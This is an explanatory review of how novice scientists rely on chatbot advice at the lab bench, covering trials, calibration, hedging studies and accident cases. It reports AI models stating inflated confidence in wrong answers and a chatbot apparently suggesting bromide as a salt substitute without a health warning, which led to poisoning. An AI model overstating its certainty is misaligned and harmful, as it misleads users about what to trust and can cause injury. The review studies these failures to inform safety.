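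The exception was a long design exercise in which all participants received the key published paper. Those without LLMs scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper already provided most of the help an LLM would have given. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. It does fit the case of the spilled culture, in which the student needed one good table more than a conversation.

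Participants often stated how confident they were, and both groups were overconfident. When participants reported 100% confidence, their average score was about 0.35 out of 1 without LLMs and about 0.45 with them. LLM users were therefore somewhat better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

Better calibration can also come with a larger number of confident mistakes. LLM users were more confident than the others throughout the study. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people without LLMs are fully confident about 10 answers in 100, and people with LLMs about 30. If the average scores are taken as the share of these answers that are right, the first group would give 6.5 wrong answers with full confidence and the second group 16.5. A laboratory therefore shouldn't take better calibration as a sign that fewer people will confidently do the wrong thing.

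### Why deference improved scores

Zhang and colleagues used an LLM and other software to classify what participants wrote about their work. They found that 83.1% of LLM users had tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But the researchers also describe participants as highly deferential to the models' suggestions.

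Novices can try to verify a chatbot's answer and still end up relying on it. A student might look for a second source, fail to understand it, and go back to the chatbot's. Asking another model may not help, because both could make the same mistake if they were trained on the same confusing web pages. The 83.1% figure counts people who tried to verify, but it doesn't measure how many of those attempts would have exposed an error. It does suggest that telling beginners to verify would be asking them to do something most already try to do.

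More deference went with better scores, as one would expect from the accuracy figures. Suppose a novice would get 5 of 100 questions right alone and the model would get 49 right. If she accepts every answer, she scores 49. If she replaces 30 of the model's answers with her own, with no particular skill in choosing which 30, she loses about 15 correct answers and gains one or two, so her score falls to about 36.

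The link is only a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way, since participants who write clear prompts get better answers and so have good reason to defer to them. Even so, the result is decent evidence that novices should rely more on LLMs when questions are very hard, the model is much better than they are, and they have no other way to settle the question.

The scores are much less informative about dangerous advice, because such advice is rare and a benchmark gives it no extra weight. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 answers would injure someone who followed them. Catching both instead of neither would raise a participant's score by at most 0.2 percentage points. A study could therefore find that complete deference to the AI produces the best average score and miss that it leads to two injuries.

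The tasks also did not let participants stop to ask someone, so they overstate the benefit of deferring to the AI on bench questions that a supervisor could answer in a sentence.

### When failure lowers trust

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, argues in Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. This is probably true while the user is reading the advice, but participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks to find out from their results whether it was bad.

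Hong and colleagues surveyed both groups in the second and eighth weeks. Between the surveys, people who had LLMs became less confident that the models had helped them, while people without LLMs became more confident that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration, effort and performance, so hard tasks alone don't explain the difference. Because the groups were formed at random, the most likely cause is the experience of using the models.

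During that experience, participants often learned that their work had failed. Cell counts showed them which cells had died, and those who sent off their DNA received its sequence within a day and could compare it with the one they had been asked to make. Few students in ordinary laboratories get such prompt and definite feedback.

In Zhang's study, by contrast, LLM users remained more confident than the other participants each time the researchers asked. The staff who ran the sessions didn't have the answers to most of the questions, so they couldn't have told participants which of those they had got wrong. The two studies measured different things, confidence in an answer and belief that LLMs are helpful, but the comparison suggests that people don't become warier of a chatbot just by using it for a long time, and that they probably need to see it fail.

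The fall in the laboratory trial has other possible explanations. Participants may have started with inflated hopes because they had just spent four hours learning to use LLMs. By the eighth week they also knew the basics, so they had less to learn from the models. A person can also find a tool less helpful without thinking it less accurate. The survey result is therefore modest evidence that seeing a tool fail corrects people's trust in it, though it agrees with the older finding that operators trust industrial equipment less after a fault.

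A beginner learns slowly even from a visible failure, because either the advice or her own technique could be at fault. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot's plan is wrong. A wrong plan always fails, but a sound plan also fails 60% of the time because she is unpractised. (In the reanalysis, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan never succeeded.) After one failure, she should put the chance that the plan is wrong at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16%. After three failures in a row, it is only about 34%.

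An experienced worker might fail with a sound plan only 10% of the time. If she also starts with 10% doubt about the advice, her doubt should rise to 53% after one failure and 92% after two. She would recheck the plan while the beginner was still working on her pipetting. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the beginner has a bad habit that spoils every attempt, repeated failures give her even less evidence about the advice.

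This may partly explain why 27 people were still using the wrong fragments in their final attempt, although they could try as often as they liked. Some may have lost faith in the chatbot by then without knowing what to do instead. An empty plate or an incorrect sequence shows that something went wrong, but not which fragment is right. Lower trust reduces overreliance only if the person has another source to turn to.

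She doesn't learn even this slowly from a silent error, such as a disinfectant mixed too weak. The bench looks clean whether or not the advice was right, so she should still put the chance of a mistake at 10%. But she may count each clean-looking bench as a success, and after twenty of them she may think the chance is close to zero.

Visible failures could still protect a novice indirectly, if a chatbot's bad DNA sequences made her suspicious of everything it recommended. The survey asked how helpful LLMs had been, so it can't be used to determine whether doubts about one kind of advice spread to another. They might not, because the models in the trial were poor at DNA assembly but fairly good at instructions for cell culture. A sensible participant might have concluded that she should distrust them only on sequences and could rely on them for everyday procedures, probably including disinfection.

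Newer models may increase overtrust even as they improve most other outcomes. If a 2026 model no longer recommends the wrong fragments, students will waste less time but have fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong.

### Injuries and contamination

Neither study measured harm from following bad advice. Hong and colleagues recorded whether and when participants completed tasks, how far they got and how many attempts they made. By those measures, a participant who grew three healthy generations of cells was completely successful, even if she disposed of the leftovers in bleach that was too weak or inhaled something harmful while working.

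The researchers took sensible precautions that would have kept such harm rare. All participants had safety training, the materials were low-risk, and, according to Active Site, trained safety officers supervised the work continuously. If a chatbot's instructions had called for mixing two incompatible chemicals, an officer might have intervened in time. A good safety record under those conditions would be weak evidence that a hobbyist would be safe in a garage, and only slightly better evidence for a student working after her supervisor has gone home.

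The same kind of records could answer the question, though. At 23 prompts a day, the LLM group must have sent about 65,000 prompts over the eight weeks. Safety specialists could search the replies for instructions about waste, disinfection and incompatible chemicals, mark the wrong ones, and check the notebooks to see which ones participants followed, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did for the DNA fragments. If only one reply in a thousand contained a dangerous mistake, they would have about 65 cases to study. Notebooks may not show this reliably, since beginners seldom write down how they wiped the bench. In a future trial, staff could test each participant's disinfectant with a chlorine strip at the end of the day.

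## Surveys, classroom observation and case reports

The novice trials produced chat logs and notebooks that researchers could compare line by line. Ordinary laboratories rarely keep similar records, so evidence about everyday use comes from surveys of scientists, observation of students and reports of individual cases.

### What scientists report

Zhou and colleagues, who built LabSafety Bench at the University of Notre Dame, report a survey of graduate students there. More than 10% regularly used LLMs to design experiments, and more than 30% rated their trust in the models at 3 or more out of 5. The paper doesn't say how many students took part. It also doesn't give the wording of the questions, so "trust" could refer to advice about experiments or to chatbots in general.

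The trust figure is not especially alarming, because 3 is the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. If the true figure is only a little over 30%, about two in three students rated their trust below the midpoint. A rating of 3 is also not necessarily too high. Zhou and colleagues gave safety questions to 50 people, mostly graduate students, who had to answer from memory. The participants averaged 65.52%, and the best scored 83%, about the same as GPT-4o. A student who expects to get a third of such questions wrong could reasonably give a chatbot 3 out of 5. But the researchers point out that experts who could look things up might score almost perfectly.

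Larger surveys have less relevant questions. According to *How AI is transforming researchers daily work*, a page from the publisher Elsevier, 58% of researchers in its 2025 survey had used AI tools for work, up from 37% the year before. Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology's news outlet, gives the sample as 3,200 people and the earlier figure as 34%. The most common uses were finding and summarising new studies (61%) and reviewing literature (51%). Neither is bench work, although a summary with the wrong concentration could end up in a protocol.

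SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* describes a smaller survey that is more directly about laboratory work. The company Cenevo collected answers from 113 professionals in 2026, and experiment design and planning were among their main uses of AI. However, only 14% worked in academic institutions, and a company's planning software may have little in common with a chatbot on a student's phone.

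Scientists don't sound especially credulous about AI in surveys, but these measure stated trust, which is only loosely related to actual reliance. In a Nature poll of 1,907 scientists, nearly 48% felt negative towards AI. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it survey finds* describes a survey in which researchers particularly trusted human expertise for optimising an experimental design. Someone who dislikes AI's effect on science may still ask a chatbot how to make a buffer. The surveys also questioned working researchers, many of whom would recognise a bad dilution, and would rarely have included students in their second week.

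*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (190researchblog) summarises a June 2024 survey with 6,215 complete responses from researchers at the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies in Germany. The respondents were broadly representative of the two organisations, but the question was too broad for the large sample to help. The survey covered AI tools in general, so someone who used software to sort microscope images could count as an AI user alongside someone who asked a chatbot for a protocol.

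A more useful survey would ask beginners about the last time a chatbot gave them an amount, a time or a choice of reagent, and what they did before using it, such as looking it up or asking a labmate. The answers would miss errors that beginners never noticed, and some people would claim to have checked when they hadn't. But even a rough figure for how often beginners check would be more useful for laboratory safety than another average trust score.

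### A chatbot as lab partner

Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger (2024), in *Generative AI as a lab partner*, filmed 19 Swedish high-school students in seven groups to find out how students use a chatbot during practical work. The students levitated a small styrofoam bead with sound from two facing speakers, then tried to calculate the speed of sound from their measurements. They had a computer with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 in March 2024. The researchers left the equations out of the instructions so that most groups would need to ask for them, and the researcher in the room stepped in only for equipment problems.

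Before the session, every group said chatbots were bad at mathematics, and three groups stressed the need to double-check facts. During it, the groups mostly accepted ChatGPT's answers as true. Afterwards, most said the answers had seemed reliable and that they had felt no need to check the theoretical ones. The students were apparently cautious about calculations but not about explanations.

One group couldn't work out what to do with its measurements. Near the end, it asked ChatGPT for the speed of sound at 22 °C, got an answer of about 344 metres per second, and stopped calculating. A student called the answer "a good average of previous research results". The number was right, but the group had abandoned its own experiment to use it. A biology student would do the same if she found her protein readings confusing and wrote down the concentration a chatbot told her to expect. If her sample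 had degraded, her notes wouldn't show it.

Another group accepted an explanation that didn't fit the equipment in front of them. ChatGPT compared the floating bead to a ball that someone keeps in the air by blowing from below. That can't explain why the apparatus had two speakers, or why the bead floated only when the speakers were certain distances apart. The students could see both facts, but an experimental result corrects a wrong idea only if someone connects the result to the idea.

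Asking more questions didn't always help either. One of the two groups that did best with the measurements asked ChatGPT several follow-up questions about why the bead floated and compared the answers with what it had observed. The students started close to the right explanation, that waves from the two speakers sometimes reinforce each other, but ended up with a wrong one, that air particles push the bead up from below. They knew too little about waves to challenge ChatGPT's answers.

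The other successful group had already studied waves. ChatGPT gave it two formulas for the speed of sound, one producing about 2,000 metres per second and the other 344. The students rejected the first result as unreasonable. That formula had the right form but a constant in the wrong units. Knowing the rough size of the answer was enough to notice a problem, even without knowing the formula. An experienced worker has the same advantage when a recipe lists milligrams of ampicillin instead of micrograms.

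Kilde-Westberg and colleagues think these two groups did well partly because they understood how chatbots work. That may be true, but seven groups are too few to separate the effect of this understanding from that of being better students in general. A student working alone also understood that a chatbot's reliability depends on its training data, but she still struggled, mainly with calculator software.

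One group said it couldn't know whether an equation was correct because ChatGPT hadn't given a source. This doubt was sensible, but the students raised it in the interview afterwards, and it doesn't show that they would have opened a source if ChatGPT had provided one.

The researchers warn against generalising from so few students, and they designed the exercise to make ChatGPT hard to avoid. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The films are more useful as evidence of how overreliance can happen. They show students giving up on their data or accepting a poor analogy for reasons that would be hard to learn from a questionnaire.

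Kilde-Westberg and colleagues also describe an earlier university study that was closer to wet-lab work, in which students used GPT-3.5 to help them develop methods for analytical and inorganic chemistry. The model often mixed correct information with vague or wrong information, and students with more theoretical and practical knowledge used it more effectively than novices. In a separate study, 102 undergraduates judged answers to three physics problems, each with one correct answer from the researchers and three wrong ones from ChatGPT. Their success depended closely on how much physics they already knew. Both results agree with the experiments in medicine, in which expertise usually gave some protection.

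### Marking the answers

Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, counted how often students believed a chatbot's wrong answers. They gave 39 students, mostly from physics and engineering, half an hour to solve four problems adapted from a physics olympiad. Twenty-seven could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and 12 could use a search engine. They chose problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve outright but could offer useful hints on. Students could rate each of ChatGPT's replies as good, neutral or bad, and two physicists judged whether the replies were correct.

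The students rated 47% of the replies as good, but the physicists considered only about 22% correct. Krupp and colleagues report that students accepted 91% of correct replies and 57% of wrong ones. These percentages are consistent only if the calculation excludes neutral ratings, which were 29% of all ratings. With neutral ratings included in the total, students accepted roughly 49 of 129 wrong replies, or 38%.

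Even the lower figure is bad, because about 49 of the roughly 78 replies that students rated as good were wrong. That share was so high partly because the researchers had made wrong replies so common. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and students had accepted right and wrong replies at the same rates as in the study, only about 2% of the replies they approved would have been wrong.

The comparison with the search engine is also interesting:

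| | ChatGPT | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 12 | 1.04 | 1.83 |
| Queries that pasted in the question unchanged | 42% | 4% |
| Students' rating of correctness, out of 100 | 58.0 | 59.6 |

Students thought ChatGPT and the search engine were about equally accurate, so a survey of attitudes would have found no difference between the groups. But they used the tools very differently. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of final answers came straight from the chatbot. A search engine returns pages that someone has to read and combine, while ChatGPT returns something that looks like a finished solution. The result fits the idea that people accept an answer when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

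The difference in scores is less convincing. Both groups scored very poorly, and Krupp and colleagues concede that the problems may have been too hard. The search group was small and mostly took part online, while everyone in the ChatGPT group attended in person. Copying would also have worked much better with a model that could solve the problems.

A written physics problem also contains everything needed to solve it, so a student can paste it into a chatbot, whereas a student at the bench has to describe the problem and, as with the centrifuge, may leave out an important detail.

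### Two reports of dangerous advice

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a case of bromide poisoning in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases. A 60-year-old man had decided to remove chloride from his diet and consulted ChatGPT. For three months he replaced table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks.

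The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't confirm what answers he had received. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the response included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man may have received a similar answer, or a better one with a warning that he ignored.

Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If ChatGPT told the man this without any indication that he meant to eat it, the answer may have been correct in general but dangerous for him. Studying nutrition at college may have made him confident enough to experiment on himself without teaching him to recognise the danger. Nothing seems to have stopped him for three months, so he had time to conclude that the substitute was harmless.

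The evidence for a second report is much weaker. *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* (Toreki, 2025), a message sent on 30 June 2025 to a mailing list of the American Chemical Society's safety division, described a Reddit user's claim that ChatGPT had recommended this mixture, which gives off chlorine gas. Toreki linked to the Reddit thread and an article about it, and presented the story as an allegation. It remains unverified. A screenshot of a chat can omit the user's earlier prompts, and anyone can fake one.

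Even if the story is true, it was posted mainly because the user recognised the danger. Someone who mixed the two liquids, coughed and opened a window without knowing the cause would have had nothing to post. Public stories about bad advice therefore come disproportionately from people who caught the mistake or were hurt badly enough to need a doctor. These stories can show that a kind of harm is possible, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm.

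Neither report concerns a laboratory, but both are relevant to one. Sodium bromide and bleach are common in laboratories, and a student who asks for a substitute reagent may say as little about her purpose as the man in the salt case apparently did.

### A step left out

Faulty instructions caused laboratory accidents long before chatbots existed. On 10 March 2016, an undergraduate in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University was collecting a dry powder from a glass vial with a metal spatula when the vial exploded. According to the university's *Oversight In Transcription Of Written Procedures Causes Explosion*, the laboratory was recreating a published synthesis, and someone had apparently omitted a step when copying it out. Without that step, the reaction produced an explosive salt. The student, who was wearing a coat, goggles and gloves, had only superficial injuries and returned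 to class the next day.

The published procedure included the step, so the error arose between publication and use in the lab. A chatbot could make the same kind of error if a beginner asked it to turn a long methods section into a short checklist. She could find the omission by comparing the checklist with the paper, but she may have asked for the checklist to avoid that work.

The university's investigators recommended that researchers consider whether any intermediate product could be explosive and use anti-static plastic tools with such materials. These precautions don't depend on more careful copying, so they would reduce the danger whether a tired colleague or a chatbot had left out the step. The student's goggles would have protected her eyes either way. However, someone still has to recognise that the product might be explosive, and a beginner working from a shortened recipe probably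 wouldn't.

### Live anthrax from an expert laboratory

Experienced staff can also trust a procedure that doesn't work. In May 2015, the US Department of Defense learned that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax spores that its staff believed were dead. They had treated the spores with radiation and seen no growth in the samples they tested, but a private laboratory that received some of the material was able to grow the bacteria. An investigation found that live spores had gone to dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad over about ten years. No one is known to have become ill, although some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

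The Dugway staff did check for surviving spores, but the treatment didn't reliably kill every spore and the test could miss a small number of survivors. Each clean result looked like further proof that the procedure worked. A clean-looking bench can mislead a student using weak bleach in the same way.

The Dugway case also complicates the advice to ask an expert or follow the laboratory's own protocol. Both are usually safer than following a chatbot, but an expert who has used a flawed protocol for years may confirm that it is fine. In this case, outsiders found the mistake because they did something different with the material. A chatbot could occasionally help in a similar way, by questioning a step that everyone in a laboratory takes for granted. A beginner would be sensible to raise such a question with her supervisor, since asking does little harm even if the chatbot is wrong.

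These two accidents show that, even without AI, a written procedure can omit a critical step and a test can fail to reveal an unsafe sample. Some accidents that involve a chatbot would therefore have happened anyway. The two accidents don't show that AI advice is dangerous.

### Why accident records could miss a chatbot

If the Texas Tech laboratory had used a chatbot to copy out the procedure, the investigators might have written almost the same account, that someone omitted a step while recreating a published synthesis. Safety offices usually want to know which substance was involved, what the person was wearing and how badly they were hurt. Unless an investigator also asks where the instructions came from, the report could blame "transcription error" or "failure to follow procedure" without mentioning the chatbot.

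The injured student may not mention the chatbot either. She might be embarrassed or worried that she broke a rule, or she may have copied the answer into her notebook and come to see it as her own plan. If she has deleted the conversation, nobody can tell whether the chatbot gave bad advice or she misread good advice. The Seattle doctors had the same difficulty, even though their patient told them about ChatGPT.

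Most such cases could go unrecorded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI advice causes 40 laboratory injuries in a year. If students report half of them, investigators ask where the instructions came from in a fifth of those reports, and half of the students they ask mention the chatbot, only two of the 40 injuries would be recorded as connected with AI. A safety office might not publish either one. This calculation also leaves out errors that nobody notices.

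Zhou and colleagues cite US Chemical Safety Board figures of 227 serious injuries and 57 deaths from accidental releases between April 2020 and July 2024. These figures aren't limited to laboratories, and national totals like these don't show whether the people involved were following a manual, a colleague or a chatbot. A shortage of documented cases would therefore be poor evidence that AI advice is safe at the bench.

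Safety offices could fill part of the gap by asking on the form where the instructions for the failed step came from, and by requesting a copy of any chat. They would also need to know how often people use chatbots when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 12 of 40 accidents involved instructions from a chatbot. If students used chatbots for half of all procedures, the accident rate would be lower with a chatbot than without one. If they used chatbots for only a tenth, it would be almost four times as high. Even that higher rate would not show that chatbots caused the accidents, because students may use them mainly for unfamiliar work, which is riskier whoever gives the instructions.

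## Whether stated uncertainty helps

The student is unlikely to learn from a clean-looking bench or an accident form that a disinfectant was too weak, so she needs to hear of any doubt before she mixes it. A chatbot can express doubt in several ways. A general warning, such as a line under every answer saying that the system can make mistakes, is the same whatever she asks. A hedge applies to one answer, as in "I'm not sure, but one part bleach to 99 parts water should work". A numerical confidence estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, such as 70%.

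Stated uncertainty, whatever its form, will help inexperienced scientists only if it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, they notice it, and it leads them to do something useful.

### The line under every answer

A novice can't use a general warning to identify wrong answers, because it appears beside every answer. At most, it could make them more careful overall. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, all written to include signs of two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each case. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

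The rate of switching was 15.9% with the notice and 15.3% without it. The paper's title calls this a failure, but the notice had little chance to succeed in this trial. The students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so few were following it to begin with. The uncertainty range also includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of switching. Because each case was ambiguous, a student who ignored ChatGPT was not necessarily avoiding a mistake.

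Beginners in the lab may have no diagnosis of their own to defend, so they may overrely on AI more, and a warning could reduce that overreliance. But volunteers in Skitka's flight study followed most of their aid's wrong directives despite a similar warning. A student who has seen the same notice under a hundred correct answers will probably stop reading it.

### What a hedge can pick out

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 bench questions and gets 5% wrong. It sounds sure in 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

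| | Sounds sure | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Share wrong | 3.9% | 13.6% | 5% |

A hedged answer is about three and a half times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one. If the student looks up all 110 hedged answers, at half a minute each, she will find 15 errors in 55 minutes. Checking 110 answers at random would find five or six. Hedges therefore help her find errors, but 35 of the 50 errors are in unhedged answers. If she treats the lack of a hedge as a reason not to check, she will act on all 35.

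A number could carry more information than a hedge, but only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the chatbot attached "95% confident" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 95% of its answers are right, but the student still couldn't tell which ones to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by picking one right and one wrong answer at random and checking how often the right one has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented chatbot scores 0.60 if ties count as half.

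Yona and colleagues report that published scores for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. If the invented chatbot sounded sure on only 30% of its wrong answers, it would score 0.80 and give 15 wrong answers that sound sure, down from 35.

A chatbot could also decline to answer when its confidence is low, but the student would then lose many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with a discrimination score of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer only about 380. This is a good argument for hedging instead of refusing, at least where the student can look things up.

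One proposal is that a hedge should reflect whether the model would give a conflicting answer if asked again. This is probably easier to achieve than a hedge that reflects whether the answer is correct, but it misses any mistake the model makes consistently. If a model has learned from many web pages that one in a hundred is a normal dilution for bleach, it may recommend that dilution every time without a hedge, even when it is wrong.

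### How well current models judge their own answers

The best recent models can be well calibrated on some kinds of question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and required a probability with each answer. It scored each answer by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and gives 25% each time would average 0.1875.

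Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, partly because it was very overconfident when recalling exact words from well-known books. None of the questions concerned laboratory work, but recalling an exact word may be a little like recalling an exact concentration. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company and generation, so two students using the same brand of chatbot may get confidence figures of quite different quality.

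Other tests give less encouraging results for strong models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI agents that answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open problems in mathematics. It estimated its chance of solving them at 61.7% on average, but solved 10.3%. Unsolved mathematics has little in common with a buffer recipe, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's good record on routine questions will carry over to unusual ones.

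The evidence closest to bench work comes from image interpretation, since a beginner may well photograph a gel or a plate and ask a chatbot what it shows. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) collected 161 such tasks from professional life science, and the best models got 26.5% right. The researchers also asked nine models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Two models rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, leaving too few lower-rated answers to compare. For the other seven, answers rated 4 or 5 were roughly 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but even the best model got only 30% of its confident answers right.

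The marking was strict, so a model that counted five cells instead of six got no credit, though that mistake often wouldn't matter to a student. Still, a rating of 4 meant "likely correct", and answers with that rating were usually wrong. Correct answers did tend to get slightly higher ratings, so a student could take a low rating as a reason to ask someone, but she shouldn't skip asking because a rating is high.

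A model's confidence can also be informative on one kind of biology question and much less informative on another. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) examined a model that selects answers instead of writing text. When the researchers set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on exam-style biology questions rose from 85.2% to 97.1%. On 32 questions about cloning DNA, it rose from 46.9% to only 57.9%. This is weak evidence, because the cloning set is tiny and the model isn't a chatbot. But the chatbots in the novice trial gave a lot of bad advice about DNA assembly, and a confidence figure that works well on textbook facts might have made those participants more confident in the wrong fragments.

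Human experts may be better than AI models at telling which questions the models are likely to get wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of experiments and found that their stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts had judged easier and more feasible to predict. A supervisor who has no time to check a whole protocol could still help by pointing out which parts a chatbot is likely to get wrong.

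*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that asking a chatbot whether it is sure won't help a student much, because models' confidence was similar for their right and wrong answers. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, with confidence as high as 60% rather than close to zero for one group of wrong answers. A student might therefore do better to paste a doubtful step into a new chat as her own idea, although the finding doesn't establish that this would work for protocols.

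### What readers take from the wording

People respond to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began with "I am certain it's". The rate was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which hardly expresses any confidence. Noticing a clear hedge is therefore probably not the main difficulty, at least when the answer is one line long, but a hedge halfway down a 40-step protocol is much easier to miss.

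Readers have more trouble when the chatbot doesn't express its uncertainty at all. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in Nature Machine Intelligence) compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with the probability that people gave it after reading the model's explanation. The study had 301 participants and used answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. On the discrimination scale from 0.5 to 1, the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so most of the information in the models' probabilities didn't reach them. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

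In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and tone of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, and the briefest version gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their discrimination scores were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A beginner who asks a chatbot to explain its dilution in more detail may therefore trust it more without being better able to tell whether it is right.

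Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the tone matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" on the least likely answers and "I am sure" on the most likely. They did this by selecting the judgements in which tone and probability happened to match. In these judgements, participants' confidence tracked accuracy better, but no participant used a chatbot that hedged in this way.

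To interpret a chatbot's hedges, a user would need to know how much doubt each phrase expresses. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistently 13 models used hedging phrases across 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's real confidence in a statement by asking the question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the statement. A phrase had a fairly stable meaning within one set of questions, but its meaning shifted between sets. Most models ranked phrases in a similar order from set to set, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For several models, it largely disappeared when the researchers left out unhedged statements.

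A student who has learned from her PCR questions that "probably" means "almost always" could misjudge the same word in an answer about lab waste. She would do better to check every hedged answer than to try to judge how doubtful each one is.

In older models, a confident tone was only a weak sign that an answer was correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to general exam questions were wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, while two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever their wording.

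### From doubt to a better answer

Most of the evidence on what people do after reading a hedge comes from medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 404 people online to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. All but one group also saw answers presented as coming from an AI search engine. These came from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and the researchers selected them so that half were wrong. One group saw answers without hedges. Two others saw hedges at the start of half the answers, with one group shown a first-person form ("I'm not sure, but...") and the other an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

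Participants agreed with 80.9% of the AI's answers when they saw no hedges and 74.8% when some answers had first-person hedges. Their accuracy was 63.9% without hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that may have been due to chance. People without any AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

Because the hedges were random, the experiment can show what a hedge does to good advice as well as bad. These are the shares of participants' answers that were correct:

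| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges helped people reject wrong answers, but when the AI was wrong and had expressed doubt, nearly half of the participants' answers were still wrong. Hedges also led some people to reject correct answers. The benefit outweighed the harm in this experiment because the AI was wrong so often. A reliable chatbot gives many more correct answers that people could wrongly reject. If readers reacted to the invented chatbot's 110 hedges as participants did to the first-person hedges, the hedges would lead them to abandon about 3 of the 95 correct answers and fix about 1 of the 15 wrong ones.

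Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory, and the three-point loss may be due to chance, so the calculation isn't a forecast. It does show that a hedge can flag the answers that need checking and still not help if readers change their minds instead of checking. If they had looked up all 110 answers in a reliable table, they would have fixed all 15 errors without losing any correct answers.

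Participants reported searching the internet for an estimated 34.1% of answers with first-person hedges, compared with 23.0% of unhedged answers. The researchers had chosen questions that a search engine couldn't answer directly, so searching may have helped less than it would for someone looking up a dilution table. But participants had nothing to do except answer the questions, and a student in the middle of an experiment with bacteria might be less willing to stop and search.

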